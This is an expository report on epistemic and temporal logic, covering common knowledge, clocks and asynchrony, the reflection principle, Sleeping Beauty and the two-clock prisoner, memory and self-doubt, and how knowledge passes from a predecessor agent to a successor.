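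If a broadcast reaches all agents within ε seconds of one another, it produces ε-common knowledge that it was sent. If delivery is certain but may take arbitrarily long, the broadcast produces only eventual common knowledge. When messages may get lost, the generals in the coordinated attack problem cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow, though they can make this very likely under suitable assumptions about how often messages arrive.

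Eventual common knowledge requires more than reaching each finite level of "everyone knows that everyone knows" at some time. If the messenger always gets through and the generals keep acknowledging each other's messages forever, they reach every such level, but they never have eventual common knowledge that the first general is in favour of attacking.

Timestamped common knowledge suits protocols that work in phases, where each processor acts at the end of phase 3, for example, even if the phase ends at slightly different moments for different processors. Its value depends on the clocks:

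- If all clocks always agree, it is the same as common knowledge when they read T.
- If they always agree to within ε, it implies ε-common knowledge.
- If each clock is certain to read T at some time, it implies eventual common knowledge.

These weaker forms lack some of the S5 properties. None has the truth property, because the agents may have their knowledge at different moments. If p changes during an interval of length ε, everyone may know p at one moment in the interval and know that p is false at another. If all agents have perfect recall and p is stable, "everyone knows p at some moment in the interval" is equivalent to "everyone will know p in ε seconds", since no agent who learns p will later stop knowing it.

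Agents can also act as if they had common knowledge when they do not. R2 could treat the message as common knowledge when sending it, and D2 could do the same when receiving it. For up to ε seconds, R2 would be wrong about what D2 knows. Halpern and Moses compare this to a database with copies at several sites, which may briefly hold conflicting records of whether a transaction has taken place. They consider this safe under suitable conditions, such as when no agent will ever observe anything that contradicts the assumption. But agents that must coordinate during that interval may fail.

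### Whether dynamic epistemic logic needs a clock

Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues proved that product updates generate only synchronous temporal models. Some logicians concluded that dynamic epistemic logic can describe only agents that know the time. In *The synchronicity of dynamic epistemic logic* (2011), Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel argue instead that synchrony comes from the way the theorem translates updates into histories, and they give another translation that does not impose it.

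In a model with one possible world and an event that can always happen and changes nothing, the usual translation treats the histories before and after the event as distinguishable because they have different lengths. The new translation makes the histories before and after an event indistinguishable to an agent whenever the event does not change that agent's epistemic situation. The result resembles the case of the agent whose local state never changes.

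This translation preserves perfect recall. At each history, the agent's record lists the information sets it has been through, omitting consecutive repetitions. The translation merges the information sets before and after an event that the agent does not notice, so the event adds nothing to the record. Records that were equal before the merging stay equal, though some that differed may become equal.

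The right translation depends on the situation being modelled. In an example from Dégremont and colleagues, one agent may learn that p is true while a second considers it possible that nothing is happening. If the second agent can see the first talking to someone but cannot hear them, it notices that time is passing, and the usual translation fits. If it cannot see the conversation, the new translation fits better. The event model is the same in both cases, so Dégremont and colleagues propose adding information about which events count as clock ticks. They also point out that if the model represents an agent's own reasoning, only the synchronous reading seems right, since the agent must have noticed something to update.

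Another approach separates sending a message from receiving it. *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2025) builds on a logic by Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Fernández González. The environment broadcasts true announcements, and each agent receives them in order but at its own pace. Balbiani and colleagues compare this to friends following a podcast. If Alice has heard the first episode, she does not know whether Bob has heard it, or which of them heard it first.

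In this logic, an agent considers only histories that contain the messages it has received so far, and assumes that there have been no other messages. Suppose Alice has received an announcement of p and Bob has not. Alice considers three histories possible: Bob has not received it, he received it before her, or he received it after her. Bob considers only one, in which nobody has announced anything.

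The actual history is not among those Bob considers possible, so K lacks the truth property here. If Bob knew at the start that Alice did not know p, he still "knows" this after she has learned p. His knowledge of plain facts remains true because the announcements never change those facts.

The logic has two notions of validity, and the difference between them concerns knowing the time. A formula is valid in the first sense if it is true whenever no message has yet been sent or received, and valid in the second if it is true after any history of messages. "Nobody has received a message" is valid only in the first sense. For the first sense, the earlier logic has axioms that reduce every formula to one about knowledge alone. For the second, Balbiani and colleagues give a complete system in which this reduction is impossible and proofs may need infinitely many premises.

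### What timestamps and logical clocks restore

Without a clock or any limit on delivery times, an agent can learn about an unpredictable event elsewhere only through a chain of messages leading from the event to the agent. Ben-Zvi and Moses, who attribute this result to Chandy and Misra, show how much more is possible when all agents share a clock and know an upper limit on how long each message can take.

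When agents know the time and message delays are bounded, they can learn from silence. Suppose Alice has agreed to send Bob a message at every step until she learns p, and messages take at most b steps. If she learns p at time t and stops sending, Bob can work out by time t + b that she knows p. Agents can also gain common knowledge from messages sent to one recipient at a time. For news of an unpredictable event to become common knowledge by a given time, it must first reach some agent early enough that the delivery limits guarantee it will reach the whole group by then. If all agents constantly pass on everything they know, this condition is also sufficient, and the agents gain common knowledge of a fact about a specific time.

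Under that protocol, a finite number of levels of "everyone knows" is enough for common knowledge. For g agents, d steps after the event, that number is (g − 1)(d − 1) + 2. With three agents and two steps, four levels imply common knowledge, but three may not.

A *logical clock* gives part of this without measuring real time. It is a counter that an agent raises at each event it takes part in, such as sending a message. Every message carries the sender's count, and a recipient with a lower count raises its own to match before counting the receipt. If one event could have influenced another through a chain of messages, the first has the lower count.

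Suppose all counters start at 0, each agent takes part in at most one event per step, and messages take at least one step to arrive. An agent's counter may then lag behind real time but never runs ahead of it, so a reading of 9 means that at least nine steps have passed. If the agent knows the lamp will go off for good at step 9, it knows the lamp is off once its counter reads 9. When the counter reads 6, the agent does not know that the lamp is on, because the true time may already be 9 or later. An agent can therefore use a clock that only runs slow to know stable facts with known dates, but it also needs an upper limit on the time to know facts about the present.

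How much an agent can learn from a clock depends on which errors are possible in the system. If the clock may be wrong by up to δ steps in either direction, the agent has to wait until the clock reads 9 + δ before it knows that the lamp is off. If the clock can run ahead without limit, the agent can never learn from it that the lamp is off. With logical clocks, one faulty agent can cause this problem for others, because every agent that receives a message with an inflated count raises its own counter to match.

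If R2's timestamp may be false, D2 no longer knows when R2 sent the message, and it may not become common knowledge that R2 sent it. If Bob's clock may run fast, he may stop waiting too early, so he can no longer infer from Alice's silence that she knows p.

An agent with an unreliable clock also can't rely on the dates in its records. If it writes down "the lamp was on at step 5" and its clock may have been wrong, it does not know that the lamp was on at step 5, and keeping the note cannot give it that knowledge. With perfect recall, it still knows that the lamp was on when its clock read 5, since this remains true however wrong the clock was.

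## When an agent can trust its own later beliefs

An agent that keeps its knowledge can rely tomorrow on what it knows today. Any agent can also trust its later knowledge now, because whatever it later knows will, by definition, be true. The claim that an agent should defer now to its later probabilities is much stronger, and it can fail when the agent forgets or loses track of time.

### Later knowledge is always true

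By the truth property of K, whatever an agent knows at a given time is true at that time. Since this holds at every point of every system, the agent also knows it in advance:

K always (K p → p)

The law holds without perfect recall or synchrony. The agent that forgets y and the agent whose clock goes blank can both be sure that anything they later know will be true when they know it.

If an agent knows now that it will know a run-based statement p at some later time, then it already knows p. This is because in every run the agent considers possible, p will be true at some time, and therefore throughout the run. So an agent can know in advance that it will find out whether x = 1, but it cannot know in advance that it will find out that x = 1 unless it already knows that x = 1.

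The guarantee does not cover beliefs that can be false, such as those a model may acquire in training. It also gives the agent no reason to defer to its later ignorance. At time 1 in run r10, the agent in the two-bit example knows that y = 0 and may know that it will soon forget this, but expecting to forget it is no reason to doubt it now. With probabilities, later ignorance is expressed as a number, such as 1/2, which raises the question of whether that number should influence the agent's present opinion.

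### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1984 that it should. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states his *reflection principle* as a formula, in which A is any event and r is any number:

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r

For example, the agent should give rain a probability of 0.7 now, on the supposition that it will do so tomorrow morning. If it doesn't know what its later probability will be, its present probability should be the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely it thinks each is.

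Halpern works mainly with a weaker form, which requires only that the present probability lie between the lowest and highest possible later probabilities. Savage's sure-thing principle is the special case in which all the later probabilities are equal. The weaker form can hold when van Fraassen's fails, so this report calls van Fraassen's the *averaging form* and the weaker one the *range form*.

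### Why reflection holds with memory and a clock

Halpern first gives each run a probability. In a synchronous system, an agent at time m considers only time-m points possible, and each run has exactly one of these. The agent's probabilities are therefore the original ones conditional on the runs it still considers possible. It drops the other runs and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

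In Halpern's example of two coins, Bob learns how the first coin landed only after Alice tosses the second. Suppose the first coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the second is fair. Bob initially gives two heads a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. At time 2, he gives two heads a probability of 1/2 if the first coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails.

Bob has updated by *conditioning*, which means that his new probability for an event is his old probability for it given what he has learned. Halpern's theorem says that this always happens with synchrony and perfect recall:

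At time m + 1, the agent's probability for a run-based event is its probability at time m, conditional on the points one step before those it considers possible at m + 1.

The proof uses the fact that the set of possible runs can only shrink. Conditioning on the larger set and then on the smaller one gives the same result as conditioning on the smaller one directly. The restriction to run-based events is necessary because conditioning cannot take an agent from certainty that it is noon to certainty that it is 12:01.

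Reflection then follows from the way information sets divide up the runs:

1. Pick a later time n. By synchrony, each run has one point at time n that matters, and this point lies in exactly one information set. The information sets at n therefore partition the runs, which means that they divide them into groups that do not overlap and leave no run out.
2. By perfect recall, the agent will never again consider possible a run it has ruled out. The runs it considers possible now therefore consist of whole groups from time n.
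3. The present probability of A is the sum, over these groups, of the probability of the group times the probability of A within the group. The probability of A within a group is what the agent will believe at time n if the actual run belongs to that group.

This gives both the averaging form and the range form. For Bob, the average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, his initial probability.

### The forgotten coin

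Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and sees it land heads. The agent knows that in a year it will have forgotten the result but will still know the date. Its probability for heads is 1 now and will be 1/2 then. Even the range form fails, because the only later probability the agent expects is 1/2. Halpern uses this case to show that perfect recall is essential to the argument. Perfect recall is also essential to the theorem on conditioning, because conditioning cannot lower a probability of 1.

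The range form can hold even when the agent might forget. Suppose the toss of a second fair coin determines whether the agent forgets how the first one landed. After seeing the first coin land heads, the agent expects its later probability for that result to be 1 if it remembers and 1/2 if it forgets. Its present probability of 1 lies within that range, so the range form holds. But the average of the later probabilities is 3/4, so the averaging form fails.

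An agent that forgets can still satisfy reflection over a longer period. Take again the agent that reads both bits at time 1 and has lost y by time 2. Its probabilities in run r01, where only y is 1, are as follows:

| Event | Time 0 | Time 1 in r01 | Time 2 in r01 | Possible values at time 2, as seen from time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| y = 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
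| At least one bit is 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 or 1, equally likely |

From time 1 to time 2, reflection fails for y = 1, because at time 1 the agent is certain that y = 1 and can foresee that it will give this a probability of only 1/2 at time 2. From time 0 to time 2, reflection holds, since the average in every row equals the probability at time 0. The agent forgets at time 2 only what it learned at time 1, so it loses nothing that it knew at time 0.

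Whether an agent can trust its later beliefs depends on whether its later information *refines* the earlier, meaning that each later group of runs lies inside one earlier group. At time 2 the groups are {r00, r01} and {r10, r11}. They refine the information from time 0, because they divide its single group, but not the information from time 1, because they merge its four groups.

In a synchronous system where every run has positive probability, the averaging form holds from one time to a later one exactly when the agent's later information refines its earlier information. The partition argument shows that refinement is sufficient. To see that it is also necessary, suppose the agent may later consider possible a run that it now rules out. The agent now gives probability 1 to the event that the actual run is among those it now considers possible, but the average of its possible later probabilities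 for that event is below 1. Perfect recall ensures refinement between every pair of times.

### Two ways to assign probabilities without a clock

Without synchrony, an information set may contain several points from one run. When Sleeping Beauty wakes in Halpern's simplest model, she considers three points possible: Monday on the heads run, Monday on the tails run, and Tuesday on the tails run. Each run has probability 1/2, but the run probabilities do not by themselves determine the probability of each point.

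The *Halpern–Tuttle approach*, which Halpern developed with Mark Tuttle, divides each run's probability among that run's points in the information set. The probability of heads stays 1/2, and the two points for tails share the other 1/2. Halpern and Tuttle do not say how to divide that 1/2 between Monday and Tuesday, because nothing in the story determines the split.

The *Elga approach*, which Halpern names after the philosopher Adam Elga, gives every point the full probability of its run and then scales the probabilities down so that they sum to 1. All three points start with 1/2 and end with 1/3, so the probability of heads is 1/3. More generally, if the coin lands heads with probability β, Beauty's probability of heads on waking is β on the Halpern–Tuttle approach and β/(2 − β) on the Elga approach.

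Halpern proves that the two approaches agree exactly when the information set contains the same number of points from every run the agent considers possible, ignoring runs of probability 0. With synchrony that number is always one, so the choice between the two approaches did not arise earlier.

On the Halpern–Tuttle approach, an agent with perfect recall still updates by conditioning, but the theorem must be stated differently. If the agent does not notice a step, it may consider both a point and the point one step before it possible. Halpern therefore conditions on the points the agent considered possible at time m that lie on runs it still considers possible at m + 1.

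Reflection is harder to obtain, because the information sets at a given time no longer partition the runs. As with the log of changes to the lamp, one run may pass through several of them. But the overlap is always of this orderly kind:

1. Suppose some run passes through two information sets, first I and then J.
2. By perfect recall, every run that passes through J passed through I earlier.
3. So the runs through J are a subset of the runs through I. Any two information sets therefore correspond to sets of runs that are nested or have no run in common.

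If we keep only the largest of these sets of runs, the remaining sets partition the runs, and the earlier argument applies. The agent's present probability is again a weighted average of its possible later ones. But the smaller sets get weight 0, so the weights are no longer the chances of ending up in each information set. Halpern's theorem therefore gives the range form, but not van Fraassen's averaging form.

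On the Halpern–Tuttle approach, Beauty assigns heads a probability of 1/2 both before the experiment and on waking. On the Elga approach, she knows beforehand that her probability will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever happens, so both reflection and conditioning fail.

Since Beauty has perfect recall in this model, Halpern concludes that the source of the trouble is the missing clock rather than the drug.

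### The case for 1/3

The Elga approach violates reflection, but this does not show that 1/3 is wrong. Elga accepted the conflict and treated the case as a counterexample to reflection. He argued for 1/3 in two steps. First, if Beauty learned on waking that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. This seems hard to deny, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday evening. Second, if the coin landed tails, she has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. So all three points are equally likely.

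The conclusion that heads is less likely than tails does not depend on the second step. Once "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" are equally likely, heads can have probability 1/2 only if "tails and Tuesday" has probability 0.

Halpern objects to the first step. He agrees that Beauty should give heads probability 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, but in the story she doesn't learn this. Her probability for heads on learning it may differ from her probability for heads conditional on its being Monday. His second model adds runs in which she does find out. On the Halpern–Tuttle approach, with the days equally likely given tails, she gives heads 1/2 in those runs when she finds out that it is Monday. When she has not found out, her probability for heads conditional on its being Monday is 2/3.

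Halpern also says that in this model she assigns heads probability 1/2 when she wakes without learning the day. His definition gives a slightly lower value, (1 − α)/(2 − α), where α is her chance of learning the day on Monday. The value is lower because, in the run where the coin landed tails and she learned the day on Monday, she also wakes on Tuesday without learning the day. This slip does not affect the contrast between 1/2 and 2/3.

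Frequencies support either answer, depending on whether one counts experiments or wakings. Over many repetitions, the coin lands heads in half of the experiments, but only a third of the wakings follow heads. The expected winnings from a bet also depend on which one counts. If Beauty wins $1 each time she wakes and names the result correctly, she can expect $1 per experiment from always saying "tails" and $0.50 from always saying "heads". If she can win only once per experiment, she does equally well either way.

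Christopher Hitchcock constructed a *Dutch book* against the answer 1/2, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Before the experiment, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, she pays $10 for a bet that returns $20 if it landed heads. She loses $5 overall however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she loses $15 on the first bet and gains $10 at her only waking. If it lands tails, she gains $15 on the first bet and loses $10 at each of her two wakings.

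Halpern answers with a Dutch book against the answer 1/3. Beauty first pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 if the coin lands heads. On waking, she pays $20 for a bet that returns $30 if the coin landed tails, but this bet counts only once per experiment even if she accepts it twice. She again loses $5 however the coin lands. Hitchcock's bets settle at each waking and Halpern's settle once per experiment, so the two books reflect the same disagreement over what to count.

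Halpern also describes an extreme version in which the coin lands heads with probability 0.99. Beauty wakes once if it lands heads and 9,900 times if it lands tails. On the Elga approach, she is about 99% sure of tails on waking, although she was almost sure of heads beforehand and knew that she would wake in any case. Someone who favours 1/3 can accept this, because over many repetitions about 99% of the wakings follow tails.

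A defender of 1/3 cannot easily give up reflection and keep conditioning, because the two are linked in general. *Superconditioning* (2024) considers shifts from one probability distribution to a set of possible later ones, and lets the modeller enlarge the space of possibilities. Conditioning can represent such a shift exactly when a generalized reflection principle holds. A drop from 1/2 to 1/3 that is certain in advance violates this principle, so anyone who wants both 1/3 and conditioning must describe Beauty's change of opinion differently. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that this can be done, and that when the problem is correctly represented, the answer 1/3 satisfies the standard Bayesian principles and is safe from Dutch books that use bets at different times.

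### The prisoner with two clocks

Another puzzle raises doubts about reflection without involving the choice between 1/2 and 1/3. Frank Arntzenius published it and credited it to John Collins. A prisoner who never forgets anything has two clocks that both run at the right speed. Clock A initially reads 6 p.m. and clock B reads 7 p.m. He knows that exactly one of them is right, and gives each a probability of 1/2. A fair coin toss has decided whether the light in his cell will go out at midnight (heads) or stay on (tails).

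There are four equally likely runs. At 11:30, true time, the light is still on in all of them:

| Clock that is right | Coin | Readings of A and B at 11:30 | Prisoner's probability for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heads | 11:30 and 12:30 | 1/3 |
| A | Tails | 11:30 and 12:30 | 1/3 |
| B | Heads | 10:30 and 11:30 | 1/2 |
| B | Tails | 10:30 and 11:30 | 1/2 |

If A is right, the prisoner sees that B has passed midnight and the light is on, so he can rule out the run in which B is right and the coin landed heads. The coin landed heads in one of the three remaining runs. If B is right, neither clock has reached midnight, so he can rule out nothing.

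Arntzenius counts this as a failure of reflection. The prisoner can foresee that at 11:30 his probability for heads will be either 1/2 or 1/3, which average 5/12, below his present 1/2. His beliefs about clock B violate reflection more clearly. If A is right, then at 11:30 he will give B a probability of 1/3 of being right. He will have that belief at 11:30 only if A is right, so earlier in the evening, supposing that he will have it then, he should be certain that B is wrong. Van Fraassen's formula would instead require him to give B a probability of 1/3.

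Reflection holds by Halpern's standard, because the prisoner's present probability of 1/2 is a weighted average of 1/2 and 1/3, with all the weight on 1/2. Halpern admits that these weights look strange, but thinks this is only because our intuitions come from cases where the agent knows the time, and there the weights are the chances of getting each piece of evidence. Here the prisoner is certain to see the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30 with the light on, but he doesn't know the true time at which he will see this.

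As for clock B, Halpern replies that the prisoner should trust any later belief he is aware of having. The prisoner can't apply this to "my belief at 11:30", because he will not know when it is 11:30.

Halpern supports the reply with a version in which clock A certainly shows the true time, the light goes out when the jailer's clock reads midnight, and the prisoner does not know whether the jailer uses clock A or clock B. The system is now synchronous. At 11:30 the light is on with probability 3/4, in which case the prisoner assigns heads probability 1/3, and off with probability 1/4, in which case he assigns heads probability 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, as the averaging form requires.

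The same sum works in the original puzzle if one asks about the moment when clock A reads 11:30 instead of the moment when it is 11:30. Every run contains exactly one such moment, and the prisoner can recognize it. This favours Halpern's diagnosis that the failure comes from specifying a later belief by a time the agent cannot identify. His formal version of reflection is less convincing as a defence. It is a weak test, because it holds here only because 1/2 is one of the possible later values.

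### Whether a rational agent may expect to forget

The prisoner has perfect memory. Most of the philosophical debate has concerned agents who know the time but expect their memory or judgment to fail. Briggs collects the main counterexamples to reflection:

- William Talbott (1991) describes someone eating spaghetti for dinner. She knows that she will later have forgotten this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti at 10% of her dinners. Her later probability for spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, but she should not adopt it with the plate in front of her.
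- David Christensen (1991) imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain to take it has no reason to share that confidence now.
- Arntzenius (2003) has a traveller go to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on a fair coin. If she goes by sea, her guardians replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. If she goes by the mountains, she keeps her real memories, but on arrival she can no longer trust them and gives the mountains a probability of 1/2.

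Talbott's diner is in the same position as the agent who forgets the coin. Her later probability is reasonable given what she will then remember, whereas the drug in Christensen's example leaves its victim with a probability that no evidence supports. The Shangri-La traveller lacks perfect recall in the logic's sense, even though she seems to forget nothing. On arrival she no longer knows which way she came, because she is in the same local state as a traveller who came by sea in another possible run and whose earlier states were different.

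Van Fraassen defended reflection with a Dutch book. The diner would pay 99 cents tonight for a ticket worth $1 if she is eating spaghetti. Once she has forgotten the meal, she would sell it for 10 cents. She loses 89 cents whatever she ate, and a bookmaker who knows how her opinions will change can plan this. A similar argument is a standard defence of conditioning, so anyone who rejects van Fraassen's argument has to explain why the one for conditioning is still sound.

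Christensen rejects both. He argues that a Dutch book reveals a fault only when the bets expose a conflict between beliefs held at the same time. He thinks believing something now and the opposite later is no more inconsistent than two people disagreeing. Briggs finds this too permissive, because inference and planning require an agent's earlier and later opinions to fit together better than those of two strangers.

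Briggs proposes adding two conditions to reflection. Under *Qualified Reflection*, an agent must follow van Fraassen's formula if she is certain that she will update by conditioning and that whatever she later takes as evidence will be true. Given some idealizing assumptions, including that her possible pieces of evidence form a partition, Briggs derives this principle from the probability axioms with an argument much like Halpern's partition argument. The principle doesn't apply to the diner and the traveller, who expect not to condition, or to the drug taker, who expects either to depart from conditioning or to mistake false evidence for true.

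Briggs's condition on evidence always holds in the logic of runs, where an agent's evidence is its information set. Perfect recall and synchrony ensure that Briggs's other condition, on updating, also holds. An agent that forgets therefore breaks only the condition on updating.

Few agents can be certain that they will never forget or misjudge anything, so Briggs also gives a version for agents who are nearly certain. *Distorted Reflection* takes the later probability and subtracts the amount by which the agent expects it to exceed what her true evidence would support. Suppose you are 90% sure that a magician named Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and sure that he will convince you of whatever he reports. If he says "heads", he is right 95% of the time, counting lucky guesses. On the supposition that you will become certain of heads, you should now give heads a probability of 1 − 0.05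 = 0.95. Briggs points out that the formula follows from the probability axioms. It shows that an agent who expects to come close to conditioning should also come close to reflection.

On this account, the Dutch book against the diner reveals *self-doubt*, which Briggs distinguishes from incoherence. An incoherent agent has beliefs that cannot all be true, while a self-doubting agent suspects, perhaps with good reason, that she is incoherent. Briggs compares this to Moore's paradox, in which someone believes p and also believes that she does not believe p. Her two beliefs are consistent with each other, but she cannot hold both without being wrong about something.

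Sarah Moss treats updating as communication between an agent's earlier and later selves. The later self first uses what it recalls from the earlier one to work out what to believe, then takes account of what it has learned since. This suits beliefs about the time particularly well. If the earlier self writes "it is noon", the later self can use the message only by reading it as "it was noon when I wrote this". On this account, forgetting is like a message never arriving, so the later self cannot be at fault for not using it.

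In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett argues that it is not. He starts with a detective who concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed the murder, and later reports this to the chief of police without recalling the clues. If memory were only testimony, the detective would now stand in the same relation to his earlier conclusion as the chief does to his report.

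Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that a rational agent should sometimes keep a belief that its evidence no longer supports. In his main example, you build an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat and switch it on. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as you, so on many views you can no longer tell from your evidence which of the two you are. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the ordinary person, because you have learned nothing that you would earlier have counted as a reason for doubt.

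He adds that becoming unsure would predictably make your beliefs less accurate and expose you to a Dutch book. It would also let you manipulate your own opinions. For example, if you found a lump that might be cancer, you could have someone make 100 copies of you with harmless lumps, and then become confident that you are a copy.

An obvious reply is that these are just the costs of losing information, like the diner's 89 cents. Schwarz answers that nothing in the story forces you to become unsure, since you could simply keep your earlier belief. This answer is about confidence rather than knowledge. By the logic's definition, neither you nor the duplicate knows which one you are, because you are both in the same local state. If the duplicate also follows Schwarz's advice, it will be wrong but just as confident as you are.

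The advice also helps only an agent that still has the belief. The agent with the forgotten coin retains no trace of heads. Schwarz contrasts his example with a more ordinary one, in which a biologist tells you that frogs have three livers and you later remember the claim but not the conversation. If you usually form such beliefs on good evidence, having the belief is some evidence that it is true. In that case your local state has lost the source of the information but still carries part of the information.

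## Successors that inherit part of a predecessor's information

An agent's information can also pass to a different agent. In the two-bit example, suppose one agent, the *predecessor*, reads both bits at time 1, and another agent, the *successor*, takes over at time 2. The *inheritance function* f maps the predecessor's last local state to the successor's first one. If f keeps everything, the successor starts in state (2, 10) in run r10. If f drops y, the successor starts in state (2, x = 1) in both r10 and r11.

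An inheritance function loses information the way a forgetting agent does, by merging states that used to differ. Verification researchers use similar functions to simplify their models. In *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), a mapping replaces some of an agent's variables with one new variable, and each value of the new variable stands for a cluster of old values. For example, a variable that records whether x and y are equal could replace x and y.

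### What the successor knows

Assume for now that both agents know when the handover takes place, that the same f applies in every run, and that the successor receives no other input. Call a state of the predecessor *reachable* if it is the predecessor's last state in at least one run. Three results about run-based statements then follow from the definitions:

1. The successor knows p exactly when the predecessor would have known p in every reachable state that f sends to the same place.
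2. All such knowledge survives in every run exactly when f never merges two reachable states.
3. The successor never knows a run-based statement that the predecessor did not know.

To prove these claims, suppose the successor starts in state s. It considers possible exactly the runs in which f maps the predecessor's last state to s. If we group these runs by the predecessor's last state, each group contains the runs that the predecessor considered possible in that state. The successor therefore knows p if p is true in every run in every group, that is, if the predecessor would have known p in each of those last states.

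The predecessor's actual last state is among those the successor considers possible, so whatever the successor knows, the predecessor knew. If f maps different reachable states to different values, the successor considers only the actual last state possible, and the two agents know the same run-based statements. If f maps two reachable states a and b to the same value and the predecessor's last state was a, the predecessor knew that it was in a, but the successor does not know this because it cannot rule out b.

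Baltag and Smets (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge*, prove close equivalents for agents that exist at the same time. Their logic has a formula for "b knows at least as much as c", which is true at a world if c considers possible every world that b considers possible there. By their Knowledge Transfer axiom, b then knows everything that c knows. We can apply the axiom to a handover by treating each run as a world, with b as the predecessor just before the handover and c as the successor just after it. The predecessor knows at least as much as the successor in every run, so the successor never knows anything that the predecessor did not.

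Baltag and Smets also prove that whenever an agent with the S5 properties does not know at least as much as another agent, it knows this. So a successor that has lost information knows that it has, even if it cannot tell what it lost. In an earlier example, a sensor sometimes misses y, and an agent that remembers only x cannot tell whether it has forgotten y or never knew it. A successor in that position still knows it has lost something, because its predecessor at least knew whether the sensor had worked.

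### Passing on only the parity

Suppose the successor inherits only the *parity* of the bits, meaning whether they are equal or different:

| Run | Predecessor's last state | Successor's first state | Runs the successor considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| r00 | (1, 00) | (2, equal) | r00, r11 |
| r01 | (1, 01) | (2, different) | r01, r10 |
| r10 | (1, 10) | (2, different) | r01, r10 |
| r11 | (1, 11) | (2, equal) | r00, r11 |

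In r10, the successor knows that the bits differ but doesn't know the value of either. It assigns probability 1/2 to x = 1 and 1/2 to y = 1.

In r01 and r10, the successor knows that at least one bit is 1, because the predecessor would have known this in both (1, 01) and (1, 10). In r11 the predecessor also knows that at least one bit is 1, but the successor does not, because it considers r00 possible. Whether the successor keeps a given piece of the predecessor's knowledge can therefore depend on the run.

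There are 16 conditions on the two bits, including the one that is always true and the one that is always false. In any run, eight of them are true. The predecessor knows all eight, and the successor knows four of them. A successor that inherits only x also knows four, so both inheritance functions lose four conditions, but not the same four.

The successor also knows that its predecessor knew the values of both bits, since this is true in both runs it considers possible. But it does not know that the predecessor knew that x = 1, because it would then know that x = 1 itself.

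Baltag and Smets give an example with the same structure. A closed box contains a penny and a quarter. One agent learns which side of the penny is up, a second learns the same about the quarter, and a third learns only whether the coins match. All three know that the first agent knows which side of the penny is up, but the other two do not know which side it is. Any two of them could work out which sides of both coins are up by pooling their information.

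### Laws that link two agents

KT1 and KT2 cannot guarantee that knowledge survives a handover, because each has the same agent's K on both sides. If K_P stands for the predecessor's knowledge and K_S for the successor's, KT2 gives one law for K_P and one for K_S. Each law links what an agent knows now to what that same agent will know later, so neither covers what the successor will know if the predecessor knows something now.

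Both agents can satisfy every law for perfect recall and synchrony even if no information passes between them. Suppose the predecessor is archived after time 1 with its memory intact and its clock running, and the successor has only a clock, from time 0 onwards. Both agents have perfect recall and know the time, so KT1 and KT2 hold for each. Yet the successor will never know that x = 1, which the predecessor will always know.

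If the predecessor no longer exists, the modeller has to decide what K_P means after the handover. *Partial Product Updates for Agents of Detectable Failure and Logical Obstruction* (2023) uses models in which an agent may be alive at only some worlds. Two worlds are indistinguishable to an agent only if it is alive in both. Under the usual truth condition for K, a dead agent "knows" every statement, because it considers no worlds possible and so none where the statement is false. KT1 would then hold for the predecessor after its death, but only vacuously.

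A guarantee across the handover needs a law with both operators. The counterpart of KT2, for the predecessor's last point, is:

K_P next p → next K_S p

In words, if the predecessor knows that p will be true one step later, the successor will know p at that step. Under the present assumptions, this holds for every p exactly when f never merges two reachable states. The proof is like that of KT2 and uses the fact that any point the successor cannot distinguish from its first point comes from a point the predecessor could not distinguish from its last point. If the successor also has perfect recall, it will always know anything the predecessor knew would always be true.

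When f merges states, the law can still hold for some statements. For example, if f passes on only the parity, the law holds for every statement whose truth depends only on the parity.

The reverse law, next K_S p → K_P next p, holds for every f if the successor gets no new input. It is the counterpart of KT5, the law for agents that never learn.

Halpern and colleagues' law that any two agents know the same things also links different agents. It does not help here, because the agents it describes never acquire information that a successor could fail to inherit.

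### Unknown handover times

If the handover can happen at different times, the successor may lose knowledge that depended on the predecessor's clock. Suppose a bell rings by step 5 if x = 1 and never rings if x = 0. After five silent steps, the predecessor knows that x = 0. A successor that inherits only "no bell so far" doesn't know this, because for all it knows the handover came at step 2. The lost statement, x = 0, is run-based, even though f dropped only the time.

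The successor can also gain knowledge from the handover itself. Suppose the predecessor has a clock but has never read x, and engineers replace it after step 1 if x = 1 and after step 2 if x = 0. A successor that finds itself running at step 2 knows that x = 1, which its predecessor did not know. This can't happen if the predecessor always knows when it has reached its last step, because the successor then learns nothing from the timing that the predecessor did not know.

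### New observations and noise

Suppose the successor makes an observation o as it starts. It then knows p exactly when the predecessor would have known "if the successor observes o, then p is true" in every state that f maps to the same value as the predecessor's actual state. For example, a successor that has inherited "the bits differ" and then observes x = 1 knows that y = 0. New observations can only rule out runs, so the successor keeps all its inherited knowledge of run-based statements.

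After new observations, each agent may know something that the other does not, without either being sure that this is so. Baltag and Smets show this with a version of the coin example in which everyone is told that the coins do not both show tails. Suppose both show heads. The agent who sees the penny knows that the agent who sees the quarter has information she lacks. But she can't tell whether she has any that he lacks, because if the quarter showed tails, he could work out that the penny shows heads. He is in the same position.

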